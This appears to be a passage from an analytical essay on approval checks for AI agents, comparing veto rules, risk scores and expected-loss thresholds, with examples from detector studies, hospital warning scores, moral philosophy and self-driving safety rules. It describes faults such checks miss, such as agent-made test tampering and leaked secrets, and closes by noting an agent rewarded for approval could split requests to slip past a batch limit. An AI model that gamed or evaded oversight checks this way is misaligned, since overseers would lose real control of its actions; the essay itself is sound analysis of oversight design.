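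The check and the tuned score wrongly refused the same two controls because the detector for secrets misclassified harmless encoded text as a secret. The published settings refused no harmless changes but caught fewer faults. Wrong refusals were a small drawback of the stricter rules in this study, but it's hard to say how much they would matter in practice, because Zabolotnii wrote the controls and the study did not measure delays, reviewers' workloads or the harm from denying a service in real use.

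The check's zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than they look, because they come from the same cases that had exposed gaps in its detectors. An earlier version of the study had 280 cases, but an internal review found that most were near-copies, with one template per type of fault repeated 20 times. Zabolotnii rebuilt the set so that every faulty case was distinct. On the first run with the new set, the check allowed seven of the 24 changes that needed review and wrongly refused three controls. Zabolotnii then improved the detectors and ran the same cases again.

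### No rule can use a detector that isn't there

To test the detectors on unfamiliar faults, Zabolotnii had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write another 124 cases, of which 79 were faulty changes and 45 were controls. Codex had access to the policy and a public description of the three conditions, but not to the detectors, the earlier cases or the results.

The check allowed 35 of the 79 faulty changes and refused one control. The tuned score allowed the same 35. The score allowed 78 at its published settings.

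Nineteen of the 35 were arguably not failures of the detectors. Two came from a defect in the test setup, and the detectors caught both once Zabolotnii fixed it. Eleven contained placeholder passwords that the detector ignores on purpose. Six weakened tests in a way that a control outside the experiment was supposed to catch. Leaving out the last two groups reduces the total from 79 to 62. With the setup fixed, the check allowed 16 of these, or 26%. One of the 16 was a write outside the permitted area, seven contained secrets and eight tampered with tests.

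The figure of 16 of 62 is fair for judging the detectors against their own specification. A company deciding whether to rely on this check alone should also count the six weakened tests, since the check would have let them through.

Either way, changing the rule for combining the detectors would not have helped. If no detector fires on a faulty change, the check finds no violation and the score is 0, so both allow it. The check did much better than a badly set score (35 against 78), but its remaining failures all came from faults the detectors could not detect.

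Besanson found the same thing in a simulation of an agent that orders stock. Three separate controls examined each order, and the combined system caught exactly the kinds of error that at least one control could catch alone. In one run of 10,164 decisions, 329 rested on wrong values that looked plausible, and neither the individual controls nor the combined system caught any of them.

A check can also miss something because it looks only at the current state. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences in which, for example, a person approves an action and the agent then changes it. A check that used only the current state gave the right answer in 12 of them. A version that also recorded what had changed since the approval got all 18 right, though Zabolotnii also wrote the expected answers. In a test of 72 simulated attempts to merge code, the full system tied with a separately written one that followed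 the same policy.

Zabolotnii calls the work a study of mechanisms and does not claim it shows that deployed systems are safe. Zabolotnii chose the conditions that the check implements, and no independent authority has established that they are the right ones. All the file-change cases come from one kind of work, and the proposition doesn't cover noisy signals or signals that vary by degree. The software for the original experiment is private, so other researchers can count its recorded decisions again but cannot rerun the experiment.

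### When adding up the signals works better

In Zabolotnii's cases, one real fault, such as a leaked password, makes a change unacceptable however good the rest of the code is. Signals can also be symptoms, and several mild symptoms together mean more than a single strong one. Hospitals have compared the two kinds of rule on real patients' symptoms.

Some hospitals call an emergency team if any one vital sign is extreme, such as a pulse below 40 or above 120. This works like a Boolean check. Others use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for each abnormal vital sign. In *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency*, Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016) applied NEWS and 44 single-sign checks to the same 2,245,778 sets of measurements from a British hospital. They looked at which patients died, had a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly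 entered intensive care within 24 hours.

At the recommended threshold of 7 points, NEWS flagged 44.5% of the measurements that came before one of these events and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the rest. The checks flagged from 19.6% to 71.2% of the measurements that came before an event. The checks that caught more than NEWS did at 7 points all raised more false alarms. Across its whole range of thresholds, NEWS caught more patients than any of the 44 checks did at the same rate of false alarms.

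Some of the researchers had helped develop or validate NEWS, and several had ties to the company whose software recorded the measurements. But the dataset is large, and the explanation is plausible. A patient whose pulse, breathing and temperature are all slightly abnormal may be seriously ill without any single extreme reading.

A hospital can also combine the two methods. Britain's Royal College of Physicians recommended calling a doctor if the total score reached 5 or if any single vital sign scored 3, the maximum. In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues estimated that adding the single-sign condition in the same hospital would have raised calls from 220 to 307 a day, an increase of 40%. Serious events detected in advance would have risen from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, or 3%, which means almost 1,000 extra calls for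 each additional event detected.

Whether this is worth it depends on the harm from a missed event and the harm from taking doctors away from other patients, which neither rule measures. Jarvis and colleagues thought the extra workload was disproportionate, but they suggested reserving single-sign triggers for more extreme readings rather than abandoning them, since it would be wrong to ignore a patient with dangerously low blood pressure because everything else was normal.

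*A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from one American hospital. The study covers 182 occasions when a single warning sign brought a team to the bedside. Only 10 of these patients had reached 7 points on NEWS, but 122 went on to a higher level of care.

This is weaker evidence for single-sign rules than it appears. Almost half of the signs that triggered a call (47.3%) had no equivalent in NEWS, including a general concern about the patient's condition. The check used facts that the score didn't, as in Lavi's account-suspension example. The study also began with patients whom the single-sign system had flagged, so it couldn't count patients whom that system missed but NEWS would have caught.

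The hospital results don't overturn Zabolotnii's. Adding up signals works when they are evidence of the same underlying danger, and a veto works when a requirement must be met regardless of anything else. The shop has both kinds of case. An earlier refund of the full price is enough reason to refuse. A new address, an unusual hour and a recently changed password are each weak evidence that a thief has taken over the account, but together they may be strong evidence.

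### A risk score is not an expected loss

Lavi's theorem concerns weighted sums, so even a version without the gap would not show that a Boolean check can replace probabilistic risk assessment. A risk score is different from an expected loss, though people often treat it as one. An expected loss has a unit, such as dollars. A score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of anything, and it doesn't show how much the shop could lose.

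Multiplying ratings doesn't turn them into an expected loss either. Many engineers rate each possible failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number". If each scale runs from 1 to 10, a moderate failure rated 5 on all three gets 125. A failure that could kill someone might be rated 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 5 for detection, and would get only 100. PTCOG (2026), an international group of specialists in particle therapy for cancer, warns that a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk, particularly when a failure is severe but rare.

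Ratings such as "high risk" and "low severity" only put things in order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that there is no correct way to multiply them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but the scale doesn't show whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad.

An expected-loss rule can block an action because of one failed condition, even when a score would allow it. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a refund that meets every condition but one: the shop hasn't verified the customer. If each of the four conditions has a weight of 0.25 and the shop refuses refunds that score 0.6 or more, this refund scores 0.25 and the shop pays it, whatever the amount.

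Now suppose 10% of unverified requests come from thieves. As in the headphones example, a theft costs the shop twice the refund plus $60 of staff time, and refusing an honest customer costs $25. Ignoring other scenarios, the expected loss from refusing is 0.90 × $25 = $22.50.

| Refund | Loss if the customer is a thief | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | Expected-loss rule |
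|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 cable | $80 | $8 | $22.50 | Pay |
| $120 headphones | $300 | $30 | $22.50 | Refuse |
| $5,000 camera | $10,060 | $1,006 | $22.50 | Refuse |

The score allows all three refunds and the Boolean check refuses all three. The expected-loss rule allows only the cable refund, because it considers how much the shop could lose. The camera refund meets three of the conditions, but these leave the expected loss unchanged, so they cannot outweigh the danger.

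The expected-loss rule is still compensatory in one way, because good evidence can lower the probability of harm. A ten-year customer writing from a familiar device is less likely to be a thief. When the possible harm is very large, however, the evidence has to be so good that in practice the rule is close to a veto. If a mistake would cost $1 million and a wrong refusal $25, the shop should refuse unless the probability of a mistake is below about 1 in 40,000.

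A risk score that assigns a finite loss to a violation can't act as an absolute veto, which is the best remaining argument for a separate Boolean condition. Some requirements apply regardless of the size of the harm. If the law forbids paying a certain person, a small expected loss doesn't make the payment legal. Assigning an infinite loss to the violation would restore the veto, but then any nonzero probability of a violation would block a payment, which would stop almost all of the shop's payments.

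An expected-loss rule can also select an option between acting and refusing, such as confirming a detail first. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stored a customer's address 60 days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent might reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. A score based only on the stored address would be the same for both shipments, because the address, its age and the confidence are the same.

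They prove that, as the cost of a mistake rises, the best decision can change from acting, to checking first, to declining without a check. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, and declining to ship costs $25. A check costs $2 and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the address is correct. By their formulas, the agent should ship at once if a mistake would cost less than about $72, check first if it would cost between $72 and $1,850, and decline outright if it would cost more. Above $1,850, even a reassuring answer would leave too much risk to justify paying for the check.

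In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated agents carrying out 20-step tasks to test the value of including consequences when ranking proposed actions by risk. They compared three rules, which ranked actions by the probability of failure, the consequence of failure, or the product of the two. Each rule gave the riskiest actions extra scrutiny, such as a trial run or human approval, and all three had the same computing budget.

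| Ranking | Tasks with a seriously harmful failure | Average harm per task | Actions sent for human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |

Ranking by probability alone did worst on both measures of harm. Ranking by probability multiplied by consequence gave the lowest average harm, as it should, because that product is the expected loss from a single action. Ranking by consequence alone was slightly better at preventing serious failures, so a company that cared mainly about disasters might prefer it. Both rules needed about twice as many human approvals as ranking by probability alone.

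These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions. Zhang and colleagues chose how often each type of action fails, how much harm it does and how well each kind of scrutiny works. They say the results rank the rules under those assumptions but do not establish how well the rules would work in deployment.

An expected-loss rule can account for the faults that detectors miss, even though it cannot identify them. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposed changes are faulty and the detectors miss 26% of those, as in the 16 of 62 blind cases. (Those cases were constructed, so the true rate could be very different.) If the detectors never fire on a sound change, about 0.26% of the changes that set off no alarm are faulty. If a fault would cost $1,000, the expected loss is $2.60, so a $50 human review is not worth paying for. At $1 million per fault, the expected loss is about $2,600, and the review is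 probably worth paying for even though the check has found no violation.

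## Judging a condition that is only probably met

A Boolean check needs a yes or a no, but the facts it tests are often uncertain. A valid login, for example, makes it likely but not certain that the right customer is writing. A check that fails closed refuses when a condition is unknown, so the result depends on what counts as unknown. If anything short of certainty does, the check will refuse every refund. If only a total lack of information does, such as when a database is down, a good guess counts as a yes.

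### Three options for an absolute rule

Moral philosophers have a similar problem with absolute rules. Kant held that people must always keep their promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Huemer (2010) asks in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* what such a rule implies when an act has a probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, of breaking it. There seem to be only three options.

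The rule could forbid the act whenever p is above 0. This would forbid almost everything, because almost any act might break a promise that the person made years ago and has forgotten. Courts could never convict anyone either, since no evidence of guilt is perfect.

If the rule applied only when p equals 1, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. Whenever p was lower, approval would depend on the consequences. Even if the ledger showed an earlier refund, the entry might be a clerical error, so a large enough benefit could justify paying again.

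The remaining option is to set a threshold t for the probability that an act violates the rule. The rule forbids any act above t, whatever good it would do, but good enough consequences can justify an act below t. Most engineers would probably choose this option, but any particular threshold is arbitrary, as D'Alessandro objected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks why the limit on the risk of killing an innocent person should be 0.1% instead of 0.2% or 0.01%. A threshold also leads to a paradox when the risk of each of two acts is just below it but their combined risk is above it.

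Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give every rule a finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, then a violation with probability p counts against it with weight p × W. W can still be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it.

### Conditions that someone can know for certain

A defender of absolute rules can reply that some conditions don't involve probabilities, because people can know whether they are met. Huemer considers a version of this reply based on the doctrine of double effect. An absolute version of that doctrine always forbids harming innocent people intentionally, but can permit the same harm as a side effect. A military pilot can't be sure whether a bomb will kill civilians, but presumably knows whether killing civilians is the aim. The pilot could then follow a rule against any risk of a violation and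 still be able to act.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith doubt that people can be certain of their own intentions, since some may be unconscious. The doctrine could avoid this objection by covering only conscious intentions. Huemer's more serious objection is that the rule is about harming innocent people, and whether someone is innocent is not a fact about the pilot's mind.

Suppose a pilot bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot claims not to have intended to harm the innocent, because the plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. This is a terrible defense, and the natural answer is that the pilot had good reason to believe the people were innocent. But how good that reason must be is again a question about probability.

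A software check seems better placed than the pilot because it can test records, but the records may be incomplete. If a program reads the ledger and finds no earlier refund for order 1182, then the ledger almost certainly doesn't list one. An earlier refund might not have reached the ledger yet, so the requirement that the order hasn't already been refunded is only probably met.

The reply does work where the record and the fact are the same thing. If the payment service pays exactly the amount in the request, the shop can check that "the amount does not exceed $500" without estimating anything. The same is true of "the agent's permission has not expired", because the permission expires on whatever date the shop enters. Other conditions are only partly a matter of record. The shop can look up whether a name is on a list of people it may not pay, but it still has to estimate whether this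 customer is the person on the list.

The shop can tell which kind a condition is by asking whether the outcome the shop wants to prevent could happen even if the record is correct. If it could, the shop still has to account for a probability.

### Getting the threshold from costs

Huemer's suggestion leads to a formula for the threshold. Suppose an action brings a benefit B whether or not it violates the condition, and a violation costs L. The expected result of acting is B − pL. If doing nothing brings no gain or loss, the action is worth taking when

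p < B / L.

For example, suppose the shop's agent needs approval to delete some old order records. Deleting them would save $20 in storage, but the shop would lose $10,000 if it had no other copy. The condition is that a backup exists. Here B / L is 20 / 10,000, or 0.002, so the shop should be more than 99.8% sure of the backup before it lets the agent delete them.

A developer might instead require 95% confidence that a backup exists, which sounds strict. The table compares the two rules, assuming that the stated probabilities are accurate:

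| Probability that there is no backup | Expected loss | Expected result of deleting | 95%-confidence condition | Cost-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 | $10 gain | Allow | Allow |
| 1% | $100 | $80 loss | Allow | Refuse |
| 5% | $500 | $480 loss | Allow | Refuse |
| 10% | $1,000 | $980 loss | Refuse | Refuse |

The 95% condition allows actions up to 25 times as risky as the shop should accept. If the risks of the deletions it allows are spread evenly between 0% and 5%, then 96% of those deletions are false permissions, and the shop loses an average of $230 per deletion.

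A 95% condition can also be too strict. If a deletion has a $20 benefit and losing the records would cost only $100, the shop should accept any risk below 20%, and the condition would block many deletions worth making. With the same benefit, 95% is the right level only when a mistake would cost $400.

The formula needs adjusting if its assumptions don't hold. If a violation also eliminates the benefit, the threshold becomes B / (B + L), which is close to B / L when L is much larger than B. If refusing causes a loss R, the threshold rises to (B + R) / L. Confirming the backup first may be better than either acting or refusing, as in the earlier example of the customer's stored address.

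This solves the problem of the arbitrary number, but the condition is no longer absolute, because a big enough benefit can justify any risk. One way to keep a veto is to cap the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 units and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. An action that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never permissible, but one with a risk of up to 10% might be, if it saved enough people.

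The shop could do the same. If no refund can benefit it by more than $5,000, and it sets the cost of a certain kind of violation at $1 million, then a refund known to involve that violation can never pass. A refund that might involve one can pass only if the probability is below 0.5%, and for most refunds it would have to be far lower. Unlike an infinite loss, a $1 million cost wouldn't block almost every payment. A cap has odd effects in ethics, because saving more lives counts for almost nothing once the total is near the limit. That matters less for a shop, because the value of its refunds really is limited.

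Some philosophers object to using expected values here because they think a reckless act that happens to hurt nobody is still worse than an act that was harmless from the start. This is plausible in some of the shop's cases. If the agent reads out a customer's address without checking who is asking, it has arguably wronged the customer even if the customer was the one asking. The shop can address this by requiring the agent to ask for a security code first. The system can record whether the agent asked, so the shop doesn't need to estimate whether this condition was met.

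### What a yes or no hides

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't keep values out of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

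In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence would suit them all.

Rudner had considered this answer and thought it only moved the problem, because a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 has accepted the claim that the probability is 0.97. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that being 97% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. I find it hard to see a decisive argument on either side, but an approval check doesn't depend on one.

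An engineer who writes a Boolean condition is in the position Rudner described. Anyone who sets "verified" to yes at 95% confidence has assumed, knowingly or not, that the harm from a mistake is 20 times the value of the action. The log will show only that the condition was met, not this assumption.

Other software may then reuse the same "yes" answer for decisions with very different stakes. Under Jeffrey's approach, the identity service would report a probability, such as 0.97, and each decision would have its own limit. With the earlier figures for unverified customers, a 3% chance of a thief means an expected loss of $2.40 on the $10 cable and about $302 on the $5,000 camera. Refusing would cost about $24 in either case. The shop should therefore refund the cable but not the camera, a distinction it could not make from a single "verified" flag.

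### A safe distance between two cars

Self-driving cars are a well-studied example of a yes-or-no condition with uncertain inputs. In 2017 Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases the rules on the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's acts could harm others. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because other cars can always drive into it, so RSS aims for a car that never causes one.

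The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Imagine that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. The smallest gap that avoids a collision is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2f,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is the weakest braking it can count on, and f is the front car's strongest braking. The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car travels.

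Suppose both cars are going 25 m/s (56 mph), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and f is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 26 m before it starts braking, and by then its speed is 27 m/s. It needs another 91 m to stop, while the front car needs 39 m. The safe gap is 26 + 91 − 39, or about 78 m. If the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², its braking distance doubles to 182 m, and the safe gap becomes about 169 m.

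RSS works as a Boolean check on this gap and restricts the car's driving only when the gap is too small. When that happens, the car must respond within ρ seconds and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof that this prevents a rear-end collision relies on the front car braking harder than the rear one. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or at the end, and the formula ensures that the cars aren't touching at either moment.

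The proof extends to a whole journey by induction. The car starts from a safe situation. If the gap later becomes too small, the car brakes, and by the argument above it can't hit the front car while braking. It either regains a safe distance or stops, and if it stops, it isn't allowed to move again until the gap is safe. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes too small.

Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that such a rule is useful because it turns the question of whether the cars will collide into a condition that a computer can test from their present speeds and positions. A simple monitor can therefore supervise a complicated driving program that nobody can fully verify. The monitor lets the program drive while the condition holds, and switches to a simple braking program when the condition is about to fail. An approval check supervises a software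 agent in much the same way.

The proof still depends on assumptions about other people's cars. Hasuo's example of an event it ignores is a comet hitting the front car and stopping it dead. A more ordinary one is a front car with unusually good brakes. The required gap changes a great deal with these assumptions:

| Assumption | Safe gap at 25 m/s |
|---|---|
| The original example | 78 m |
| Response time of 0.3 seconds instead of 1 | 50 m |
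| Front car can brake at 9.8 m/s² (1 g) | 85 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 117 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 169 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. A higher value of f covers more of the cars on the road but makes the car drive more defensively, and treating every front car as if it could stop instantly would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values. Whoever picks 8 m/s² accepts that some front cars will brake harder, so the choice involves a judgment about probability and consequences, even though the formula includes neither.

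### Ice, hills and bad readings

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how real road conditions affect the rule. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye and supported the research, so the criticism comes from people who wanted RSS to work.

Their main concern is that how well a car can brake is uncertain. On a flat road, its deceleration can't exceed the friction coefficient μ times gravitational acceleration, so braking at 4 m/s² requires a μ of at least 0.41. Worn tires, overheated brakes or a splash from a puddle can weaken the braking further. In a curve, turning uses some of the grip needed for braking.

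Braking is weaker downhill, because gravity pulls the car forward and the tires press less firmly on the road. On a downhill slope of angle θ, the maximum deceleration is g(μ cos θ − sin θ). If the road drops 10 m for every 100 m of horizontal distance and μ is 0.1, as it might be on ice, this is zero, so the car can't slow down at all and no following distance is safe.

The two cars may also have different amounts of grip on the same road. Koopman and colleagues imagine a front car braking hard on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tires on ice. The 169 m example is a milder case. If the rear car keeps a gap of 78 m because its software assumes it can brake at 4 m/s², but it can brake at only 2 m/s², then by the same equations it would hit the stopped front car at about 19 m/s (43 mph). The check would have approved the gap until the front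 car braked.

Sensor errors can also make the calculated gap too short. If the front car is going 23 m/s but the sensors report 25, the safe gap is 84 m, but the calculation gives 78. Averaging many readings reduces random errors, but there is always some chance of a run of bad ones. Koopman and colleagues warn that taking enough readings to make this chance negligible might be impractical, because a car has so little time to react.

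They also found a collision that the formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes could hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is farther back. Suppose both cars are going 25 m/s, the response time is 1 second and a is 2 m/s², but now the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4. The original formula gives a negative number, so it requires no gap. But the rear car gains 3 m during the response time and another 4.5 m before it slows to the front car's speed, so it needs a gap of at least 7.5 m.

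This doesn't refute the original proof, which assumed that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front one, an assumption Hasuo calls crucial. But a programmer who applied the formula where that assumption fails would get a wrong answer with no warning. Koopman and colleagues supplied a corrected equation for such cases.

### Moving the probability to one place

Koopman and colleagues show why assuming the worst about every uncertainty is impractical. They calculate safe gaps between two cars, both going 25 m/s, for many combinations of braking ability, and the gaps range from 1.4 m to 727 m. A car that always kept a 727 m gap would be useless on a dry summer road.

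Another response is to put probability distributions into the formula. They reject this too, because it would give up much of the benefit of a proof. They also reject choosing a "worst case" that is only probably the worst, which they say "simply buries the problem".

Their own proposal is to divide the conditions in which a car may drive into many small sets, such as one for flat, dry pavement and another for icy hills. Each set has fixed limits on friction, slope and the other quantities, so engineers can prove that a certain gap is safe throughout the set. The only thing left to estimate is whether the car has selected the right set.

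This might look like shuffling the uncertainty around, as they admit, but there is a real gain. If the proof for each set is correct and the car does what the rule requires, then

probability of causing a collision ≤ probability of having selected the wrong set.

Engineers can then concentrate on estimating one probability from indirect evidence. If the temperature is below freezing and it has rained recently, the car should switch to a set that allows for ice, even if its sensors haven't found any. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow down in case a child follows.

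Huemer's three options apply here, because the car needs a threshold for how likely ice must be before it stops using the rules for dry roads. If any chance of ice were enough, it would drive very slowly for most of the winter, and if certainty were required, it would already be sliding before it switched. A threshold based on the consequences of each error seems the natural answer. A shorter gap brings very little benefit and a crash does great harm, so even a small chance of ice should be enough to switch. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between sets of rules for later work.

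In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system along these lines. Every two seconds, an AI model uses the image from the car's front camera to label the road as dry, wet or snowy, and to label the weather, time of day and lighting. The software converts these labels into a friction coefficient and a measure of visibility, which set the limits for a separate controller that drives the car. On a snowy road, the limits tighten before the car loses grip.

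The system completed every trial in a driving simulator and outperformed both a conventional controller and another that used a similar AI model. Yang and colleagues describe the limits as formally guaranteed, but the guarantee depends on the labels being correct. The model must choose exactly one label of each kind and gives no measure of confidence, so a road that is probably wet and possibly icy is labeled "wet". The labels cover the conditions available in the simulator, plus snow that the researchers added by hand, but not ice, so the trials provide little evidence about roads that fit none of them. A car traveling at 25 m/s also covers 50 m between assessments of the road.

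*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) adds an intermediate verdict, "guarded", for cars that send some of their computing to a remote server. Waiting for the server lengthens the response time, so the car needs a larger gap. A situation is guarded if the gap is too small for the slower remote response but still large enough for the car to switch back to its own computer and respond in time.

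In the earlier example, suppose the remote response takes 1 second, while switching back and responding locally takes 0.5 seconds. The safe gaps are then 78 m and 58 m. At 65 m, the car keeps using the server but gets its own computer ready, and below 58 m it switches back and brakes. The intermediate result shows that the car is close to a limit, which a yes-or-no result would not. The check still treats the response times and distances as known, so it doesn't account for uncertainty in them.

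*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) takes the approach that Koopman and colleagues rejected and includes probability in the guarantee. It starts from the probability that a robot's sensors will detect an unsafe area, which depends on where the area is relative to the robot. It then derives a limit on how often missed detections will lead the robot into danger. This guarantee is weaker than "no collision", but it covers missed detections, which the original RSS proof leaves out.

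### A failure rate for the sensors

RSS has always relied partly on probability. Its proof covers the car's decisions, but a car can't respond to an obstacle it doesn't detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore set a separate, probabilistic target for sensing. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they wanted dangerous sensing errors to be a thousand times rarer, or one per billion hours.

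They counted two kinds of error. A "miss" is a dangerous situation that the sensors report as safe. A "ghost" is a safe situation that the sensors report as dangerous. Ghosts can also cause a crash if the car brakes hard needlessly with another car close behind.

Testing a system for billions of hours is impractical, so they proposed three separate sensing systems that vote. The car misses a danger only if at least two of the three miss it. Suppose each has a probability of at most p of a miss, and any two miss together at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent. There are three possible pairs, so the probability that the vote misses the danger is at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, which gives a total of at most

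6cp².

If c is 1 and p is one in 100,000 per hour, this comes to 0.6 per billion hours, which meets the target. Each system then needs testing for only about 100,000 hours.

The weak point is c, because if two systems fail together 100 times as often as independent ones would, the limit rises to 60 per billion hours, far above the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons to expect a low value. For example, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, both have trouble in snow, but cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to detect things that aren't there. This reasoning is sensible, but it isn't a measurement of c. Confirming c directly would take about as much driving as the voting scheme was meant to avoid, because two independent systems that each failed once in 100,000 hours would fail together only once in 10 billion hours.

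*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses the same multiplication for a less demanding target of 10 million hours between failures. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 100 million hours. They would still meet the target if they failed together up to ten times as often as that.

Mobileye says it applies the two kinds of standard separately. It judges sensing by the average time between failures, because whether a car was in front is a clear matter of fact. For driving decisions, where RSS applies, it aims for "zero events", which covers only accidents that the car causes under the rule's assumptions.

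By 2024 Mobileye had two requirements for the system as a whole. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, say that a self-driving car should go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and that it should eliminate "unreasonable risk". They think matching the human average is not enough, because human statistics include drunk and distracted drivers and because people expect drivers to avoid recklessness as well as accidents.

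Driving Vision News reports in *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* that in 2025 Mobileye gave failing to handle a baby lying on the road as an example of an unreasonable risk, and two tires going flat at once as an example of a reasonable one. Both events are so rare that they would hardly affect an average failure rate. Mobileye has therefore added a requirement that a good failure rate can't offset, and somebody has to decide which rare events it covers.

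## Adding up the risk of many permitted actions

A threshold that is right for one action doesn't limit the harm from thousands of them. Suppose every action that the shop's check permits has a 0.001 chance of causing serious harm, and the chances are independent. The chance that n actions all turn out well is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Permitted actions | Chance of at least one harm | Expected number of harms |
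|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

A check that evaluates one action at a time gives the same result for the thousandth action as for the first. That may well be correct, since the thousandth action is no riskier than the others. But the check never calculates the total risk, so the shop can reach a 63% chance of serious harm even if the check never refuses an action.

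### When failures share a cause

The 63% depends on the failures being independent. The expected number of harms doesn't, because it is always the number of actions times the probability. Here are four possibilities for 1,000 actions that each have a 0.001 chance of harm:

| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one harm | Average number of harms if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one action, chosen at random, goes wrong | 100% | 1 |
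| Independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| Ten groups of 100, each failing as a group | 1% | 100 |
| All fail together or none does | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Independence is a doubtful assumption for software agents. If the shop runs many copies of one agent, they share a model and a ledger, so one bug can affect every refund that day. Shared causes make a bad day rarer but much worse. If every harm costs the same, the expected loss is the same in all four rows, so a shop that could survive one $10,000 loss but not a thousand would also need Kaplan and Garrick's damage curve.

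### Two skiers and one bullet

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith use the way risks add up to argue against moral rules that rely on a probability threshold. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless that skier is shot. The moral theory they consider requires killing a deliberate attacker to save others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a threat by accident. Nobody can tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

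Suppose the theory forbids shooting a skier who is more than 10% likely to be innocent, and each of two skiers has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is about 17% (2p − p², where p is 9%), so the theory forbids shooting both.

One reply is to judge each shot separately and ignore the combined risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the obvious problem with a shooter skilled enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. That shot would be a single act with a 17% risk, so the theory would forbid it while permitting the shooter to kill the same two skiers with two bullets.

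Software can have this problem too, because an agent can often do the same work with one command or with many. Suppose the shop's check refuses any request with more than a 1% chance of a serious error, and each refund has a 0.1% chance. The check approves 200 refunds submitted separately but refuses the same 200 submitted as one batch, because the batch has an 18% chance of at least one serious error. An agent rewarded for getting approval would learn to split its requests.

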